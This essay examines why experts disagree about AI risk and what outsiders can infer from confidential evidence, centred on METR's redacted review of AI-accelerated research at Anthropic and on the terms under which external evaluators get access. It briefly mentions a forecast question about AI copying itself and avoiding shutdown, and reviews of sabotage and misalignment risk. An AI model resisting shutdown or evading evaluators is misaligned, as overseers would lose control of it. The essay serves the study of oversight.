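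The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly disagreed on some ordinary capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance to a milestone in AI coding by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 65%. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems, compared with 10% from the concerned participants. The groups disagreed much more about dangerous behaviour. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance to the finding about copying and avoiding shutdown, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

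The 5% figure is for a single question, and several surprises together could have a larger effect. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most questions. When they spent an hour on one, about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after such events fell from 37% to 17%. Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of most cruxes is also uncertain.

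### Agreement over a thousand years

Different expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% probability and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

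The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being. The rows of the table are separate medians, so they do not add up exactly.

| When AI first causes a bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

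Nobody has a track record of forecasting over such periods, so the similar totals in the last row are weak evidence of a shared view. The sceptics' reasons for expecting later dates are more informative. They thought AI would need capable robots to gain power over the physical world, some important tasks would still require people, and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

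The remaining explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and thought extinction would require a long series of failures. The concerned group thought survival would require a long series of successes, reasoning from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Vox described this as a dispute about who has the burden of proof. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred this explanation from participants' comments and did not test it directly, so "worldview" may partly be a label for disagreement that the other explanations did not account for.

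A worldview can also contain evidence in the form of impressions from experience. Superforecasters have learned from many resolved questions how often dramatic change occurs, and they have had the regular feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires. But most of those questions were about geopolitics over less than two years, and that experience may be a poor guide to AI over a century.

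The participants argued mostly from public material, and eight weeks of sharing their reasons barely changed their views. Lifting confidentiality would therefore probably not end the disagreement about long-run risk. The study is weaker evidence about cases like the researcher's, where one side has used a model the other has never seen. At least one concerned participant did withhold evidence. This person thought existing methods could be combined to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but declined to explain how "in a relatively public setting like this."

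### Where public arguments part ways

People outside the experiment also often disagree about how AI will develop and what it will cause. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk since 2018. They used several language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

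The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs with incompatible conclusions. They searched each pair for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
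| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

The pattern differed for other risks. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Guests discussing AI companions often disagreed about what counts as a real human connection, which no test of a model's abilities can settle.

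This method is poorly suited to detecting tacit evidence. About three quarters of the conclusions in the podcasts relied on at least one unstated premise, which the language models had to reconstruct. If a guest's real reason was a feel for how models fail, the analysis would either miss it or replace it with a tidier argument. Confidential test results can't appear among the current facts either, so the low share of factual disagreement does not show that insiders and outsiders know the same things. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking how well the models summarized the speakers, who may themselves have left out tacit or confidential evidence.

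### Capability or consequences?

Economists similarly disagree about how AI will affect growth and employment. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

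A person's overall forecast should be an average of their forecasts for the scenarios:

overall forecast = sum of (probability of each scenario × forecast in that scenario)

Two people can therefore disagree because they give the scenarios different probabilities, or because they expect different outcomes in the same scenario. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% a year unless progress is rapid. If they agree that rapid progress would bring 3.5% growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.15% and 2.6%. If they both give rapid progress a 25% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 6%, their overall forecasts are 2.25% and 3%.

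Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to estimate how much each source of disagreement contributed to the spread of experts' forecasts about the long-run economy. The disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The average economist already gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. Forecasts also varied more within groups than between them, so we can infer fairly little about someone's forecast from knowing that they are an economist or work at an AI company.

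The decomposition may make disagreement about capabilities look too small. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. An economist who expects AI to keep improving quickly after 2030 will predict larger economic effects in the rapid scenario, and the calculation will count this as a disagreement about effects. Two people may also imagine different systems when they read the same description.

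Even so, the researcher could release all her company's results without settling what AI will do to the economy. The claim about 2028 is different because it is almost entirely about capability.

Estimates of danger depend on both the pace of progress and its consequences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe of that scale.

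### Did forecasts converge as evidence came in?

These figures on catastrophe come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Members get new questions about once a month, and the institute analyses their written reasons as well as their numbers. Because many of the same people take part each time, the institute can track how their opinions change.

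The fourth wave, in late 2025, covered AI research and the companies that do it. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, but sometimes for opposite reasons. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 86. Some panelists thought the rapid construction was part of a financial bubble, while others thought better AI agents would let companies greatly increase revenue without adding staff.

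People can interpret even a surprising public result differently. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard programming benchmark, more than twice what the median expert in that wave had expected for 2026, which one person might see as progress arriving years early. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, when earlier models had already solved three between them, so another person might see it as a gain of two problems.

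In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question for the first time. It had asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected levels:

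| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. We would expect this if experts and superforecasters followed the same news and the superforecasters started further behind. But the institute publishes the results of each wave, so some superforecasters may simply have moved towards the experts' earlier answers.

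Individual answers also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. That last group came to expect much less of AI during nine months in which models improved quickly. The expert and superforecaster averages moved closer together, but this doesn't show that individual panelists did.

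On some questions, the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. Their median forecast for when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had been superforecasters, though that project asked about catastrophe and involved a small, selected group.

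New evidence sometimes arrived before the survey closed. When the wave opened, the longest such task a model could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with three days of the survey left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

One person can change their mind much more than these averages suggest. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, if not more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which outsiders could follow without access to any company's secrets.

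We can't infer from this one case how often public evidence changes people's minds, since those who keep their opinions rarely announce it. Patel's inference also depends on success in mathematics carrying over to AI research. If the professor accepts every new proof but doubts that this will happen, the year's progress in mathematics should raise his estimate for 2028 only a little.

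## What can outsiders conclude when the evidence stays confidential?

People with the right training can check a published proof, but it is much harder for outsiders to check how far AI has sped up research inside an AI company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records. METR published its conclusions on November 5 but could not publish most of the evidence behind them, so readers had to decide how much to believe.

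### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether important bottlenecks would limit that acceleration. According to METR's summary, which Zvi reprints, the evidence it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents.

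Two Anthropic employees, whom METR considered the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration, spent a great deal of time collecting and analysing data. METR therefore depended partly on the people it was assessing. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

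Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. METR calls this conclusion subjective, and some of the team disagreed with it.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration,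 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore give only weak support for a doubling, and METR's conclusion also depends on evidence that readers cannot see.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of their ideas.

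METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant one that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so further information could change it again.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

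Experts bound by secrecy can usually still share their estimates. In this case, the company's redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A reader can still use METR's starting view to estimate how strong its hidden evidence is. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Suppose its staff first thought there was a 20% chance that progress had sped up by at least half, and ended at 80%. Their odds rose from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. If the published benchmark graph accounts for a factor of 4, the hidden evidence accounts for the remaining factor of 4. A reader who puts the chance at 30% after studying the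 graph, and who trusts METR's judgement, should multiply odds of 3/7 by 4 and move to 63%. Multiplying by the full 16 would count the graph twice and take the reader to 87%.

### Two versions of the August report

METR's access also showed how much information a company can lose when it summarizes its own confidential evidence. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relays the report's claim that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. METR later read a private version of the report, and Brinsa quotes from both.

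| | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Best estimate just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from private figures | 1.97, on one leading indicator |

The public version correctly stated that the best estimate of the speed-up was below 2, but it left out how close to 2 the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of a speed-up of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

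We can roughly estimate the loss by comparing odds. Suppose the experts who wrote the private report thought there was a 30% chance that the speed-up exceeded 2, while a reader of the public summary put the chance at 5%. The summary would have reduced the odds from 3/7 to 1/19, a factor of about eight, even though it contained no false sentences.

The missing information mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes warning thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had little reason to suspect that the models might have crossed it.

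The correction came almost twelve weeks after the report was published. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the report was already a month out of date when it was published, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, could have requested an external review but had not. When METR reviewed the previous risk report, it could rely on months of public experience with Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders have no such check on a model that stays inside the company.

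The two versions don't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because people who shorten a careful estimate to one sentence often drop the uncertainty first. Still, readers who see a similar "not yet" in the company's next report should give more weight to figures just below the stated limit.

### Reactions to the redacted assessment

In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that giving other companies a roadmap would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is consistent, since anyone who thinks acceleration is dangerous should hesitate to publish instructions for it. But it is a better reason to hide Anthropic's methods than to hide how fast its models are improving.

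McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement adds little, because METR drew its conclusions from data that he and his colleagues already had.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion than the assessment's headline. Zvi reports that, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her conclusion depends on how fast progress is and on what the policy means. Outsiders can check her interpretation of the policy even if they have to take her claim about speed on trust.

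Sceptics questioned what the speed showed about AI. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after the assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-time benefit from this kind of training a year later.

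METR listed Anthropic's unusually slow early progress among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It had also seen internal data on reinforcement learning that could help separate the two explanations, but readers have not seen that data. Both explanations predict that the benchmark scores would start to rise about twice as fast, so outsiders cannot tell them apart from the public graph. For now, an outsider who wants to know AI's share has little to rely on except METR's guess of 80%. Later scores should help distinguish the explanations, because a one-time benefit would leave the pace at about double, while AI that speeds up its own development could push it higher.

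dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the benchmark graph without trend lines, with only the public models, and with only the largest model of each period. dprkay thinks the scores jumped when Anthropic developed its Mythos models and then rose about 1.63 times as fast as before. That is below METR's central estimate but well within its range, so someone with only the graph could get fairly close to METR's conclusion about speed.

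The graph is much less informative about real work. Naam found that AI did far worse on actual tasks at Google and OpenAI than benchmark trends implied. He could not make the same comparison for Anthropic because the company had not released data of similar detail and quality. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it does not settle Naam's objection.

Zvi was surprised that other people were surprised. People inside the companies had been saying for months that what they saw pointed to rapid progress, so readers should have expected an inspector with the same information to reach a similar conclusion. Zvi argues that if readers changed their minds a great deal, their earlier estimates must have been wrong.

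Zvi's criticism is only partly right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that progress has doubled, and expects METR to report a doubling with a probability of 75% if it is real and 15% if it is not. There is then a 39% chance that METR's report will raise her estimate to 77%, and a 61% chance that it will lower it to 16%. These average out to 40%, so neither change would show that she had made a mistake. The criticism does apply to someone who was confident beforehand that METR would report a doubling and still kept a low estimate, and to anyone who ignored the insiders entirely. But a reader who had discounted the insiders because they might have said the same thing even if it were false had good reason to change her mind when METR agreed with them.

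### Statements from companies with something to gain

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much a listener can learn from the "cheap talk" of someone with a stake in the answer. Cheap talk means statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. They found that such statements can still convey information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, but only in rough categories.

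For example, suppose a company's true speed-up is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and the company would like outsiders to believe a figure 0.2 lower than the truth. If outsiders believed any exact number it gave, a company at 2.4 would say 2.2. But they can believe the company if it says only whether the speed-up is above or below 2.4. On hearing "below", they estimate 1.7, the midpoint between 1 and 2.4, and on hearing "above", they estimate 2.7. A company at exactly 2.4 would like them to believe 2.2, which is equally far from both estimates. A company with a lower speed-up therefore prefers to say "below", and one with a higher speed-up prefers to say "above", so neither has a reason to lie.

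No finer set of categories would be credible in this case. If the company wanted an estimate at least 0.5 below the truth, outsiders could learn nothing from what it said. Outsiders might therefore believe a rough claim like "not yet by a factor of 2" even when they would not believe an exact figure of 1.97 unless the company let somebody check it.

The theory is different when a company has proof but may choose to withhold it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom showed why people can learn from silence. Suppose investors want fast progress, and a company's speed-up is equally likely to be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. The company can publish proof of its speed-up for free, and investors know it has that proof.

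1. If every company stayed silent, investors would assume the average, 2. Companies at 2.5 and 3 would therefore publish.
2. The silent companies would now average 1.5, so a company at 2 would publish too.
3. Only companies at 1 and 1.5 would be left, with an average of 1.25, so the one at 1.5 would publish.
4. Investors could then infer that any silent company was at 1.

This reasoning fails when publishing does a company enough harm, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose publishing helps competitors, and the company considers this as bad as investors lowering their estimate by 0.6. Companies at 3 and 2.5 still publish, but a company at 2 would end up with only 1.4 after subtracting the harm, compared with 1.5 if it stayed silent. Investors can then conclude only that a silent company is somewhere from 1 to 2. If the harm is 1 or more, no company publishes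 and investors learn nothing from silence.

Anthropic says that publishing would have serious drawbacks, which is plausible for methods that rivals could copy. Its redactions are therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something embarrassing. They might even cover its most impressive results, since competitors would gain more from better methods. A company with no special methods could give the same excuse, but METR saw the redacted evidence and found it informative.

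We also need to know what the company wants people to believe. At the time of METR's assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what KSL called possibly the biggest such offering ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose models are improving quickly, while regulators might restrict it for the same reason. So when evidence is missing, an investor could suspect slow progress and a regulator could suspect dangerously fast progress, and Milgrom's argument cannot settle which of them is right.

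Having two audiences can also make a company more believable. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) showed that a public statement can sometimes be credible even when the same statement made privately to either audience would not be. If Anthropic exaggerates its progress, it may impress investors but alarm regulators, and understating it may do the reverse. The incentives to exaggerate and to understate will rarely cancel exactly. Statements in the documents for a share sale also aren't pure cheap talk, because investors can sue over false ones.

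Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to improve their models more slowly. His statement could be good evidence that he considers progress dangerously fast, because it may displease investors. But a company that thinks it is ahead could also benefit if its rivals slow down, so the statement is not clearly against Anthropic's interests.

### Should policy wait for public reasons?

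A government that acts on METR's conclusion would impose rules for reasons that most citizens cannot examine. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to something similar in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government therefore owes people an explanation, especially when a policy is costly or hurts some of them much more than others.

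Narayanan and Kapoor write that a forecaster can justify a forecast by how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, or by a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. For human extinction caused by AI, they find neither a suitable set of past events nor such a theory. That leaves personal judgement, and they doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows that someone can estimate the probability of a rare, unprecedented catastrophe.

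Their argument that forecasts are unreliable applies less to METR's estimate, which concerns a measurable change over the past year. But their demand for public reasons applies at least as strongly. There is very little evidence for extinction forecasts to examine, whereas the company that would have to follow the new rules is withholding the evidence for METR's estimate.

One reply is that waiting for better public reasons is also a choice, with its own risks. Suppose a rapid acceleration would do 10 units of harm unless the government responds. Sending inspectors into AI companies would prevent that harm but do 1 unit of harm itself, and halting the training of new models would prevent it but do 8. Inspections are worthwhile if the probability of a rapid acceleration is above 10%, and a halt is worthwhile only if it is above 80%. The reader who reached 63% after taking METR's hidden evidence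 into account should favour inspections but not a halt. If METR is right, AI will also advance as much while a government waits a year for publishable evidence as it used to in two years.

This reply does not remove the danger that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If governments acted whenever a company showed worrying evidence to a few chosen people, companies could influence policy by choosing what to show. An established company might welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller rivals.

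Governments already act on confidential evidence in other fields, as when drug regulators study trade secrets that patients never see. People accept this partly because they can examine the rules the regulator follows, its independence from the companies, and how its past decisions turned out. METR, by contrast, has no legal power to demand records, and outsiders cannot yet compare many of its judgements about confidential evidence with what later became public.

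A policy needs public reasons most when it would restrict people, and much less when its purpose is to obtain evidence. A legislator can argue for inspections by pointing out that Anthropic's public report made the speed-up seem smaller than its private one did. Anyone can understand that argument without seeing a redacted page, and it doesn't require proof that progress has doubled. Zvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

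### How to make secret evidence more useful

A trusted intermediary such as METR can examine evidence that a company won't publish. METR has no direct financial interest in how fast Anthropic appears to be progressing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also needs the companies' permission to return, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

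The terms of access affect how much readers can infer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a much weaker agreement than METR's November team had. Apollo Research has negotiated detailed terms with OpenAI, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reprints them.

| Assessment | What the company may do | What the reviewers may tell readers |
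|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment risks, October | Redact any part or block publication | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

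Anthropic did not use its powers in October, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. But a right to block publication makes every published review less informative, because readers can't tell how many others a company has suppressed. Ronald Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that people learn much less from silence when they don't know whether there was anything to disclose. The November agreement avoids this problem for redactions, because METR could tell readers that something had been redacted.

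Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep some awkward remarks private by declining to confirm them, but Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Having several reviewers examine the same evidence and report separately would reduce the risk that one reviewer's misreading misleads outsiders. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether progress has doubled, and their errors are independent. If a reader initially thinks a doubling is 50% likely and all three report one, she should be 98% confident. But if there is a 10% chance that the company's records would lead any competent reviewer to the wrong answer, she should be only 89% confident, and adding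 more reviewers could not raise that above 90%. At least one reviewer should therefore be able to collect new data, for instance by testing an unreleased model.

OpenAI's arrangement provides less of this protection than it might seem to. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but each will concentrate on different questions. Together they will cover more ground than one reviewer could, but they will not necessarily check one another's answers. By contrast, METR alone examined internal models from four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report could state that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted additional information important to its conclusions. Using a single reviewer makes it easier to compare companies, but any mistake in METR's approach could affect all four.

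Separate reports would also reveal disagreements that a team's joint conclusion hides. If METR published each team member's estimate of the acceleration, readers could see whether the dissenters estimated 1.8 or 1.2. A company would need a good reason to object, since the estimates reveal little about how it trains its models.

A table of redactions can help readers judge what they are missing. METR's assessment lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss in one such table. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, the company's stated reasons for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they were material.

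Such a table would be more useful if it also gave the direction and strength of each piece of evidence. METR might say that hidden data on training efficiency doubled its odds that progress had sped up by at least half, that the company's forecast for its next model tripled them, and that interviews about delays multiplied them by 2/3. If the three are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4. A reader who starts at 30% and distrusts company forecasts could leave out the factor of 3 and multiply her odds by 4/3, which would raise her probability to 36% instead of 63%.

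METR may not have been able to give such precise figures. It found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Even disclosing the direction of a piece of evidence might help a competitor, for example by showing that a new training method works. Ranges such as "between 1.5 and 3" would reveal less and reflect METR's uncertainty more accurately.

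Finally, companies could agree to publish the same measurements at regular intervals. They would have to choose the measurements before seeing the results, so that none could publish only the figures that suited it. They would also need to fix the method of analysis, because METR's benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions.

Useful measurements would include benchmark scores for internal models and the date each model became available to most employees. METR used such dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. To address Naam's objection, companies could also report the length of tasks their models can complete in real projects, as Google and OpenAI have begun to do.

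Companies might learn to make these figures look good without making their models much better at research, so outsiders would have to check some of the figures. But a common set of measurements would largely answer McCandlish's objection, because a company can publish how quickly its models are improving without explaining how it trained them.
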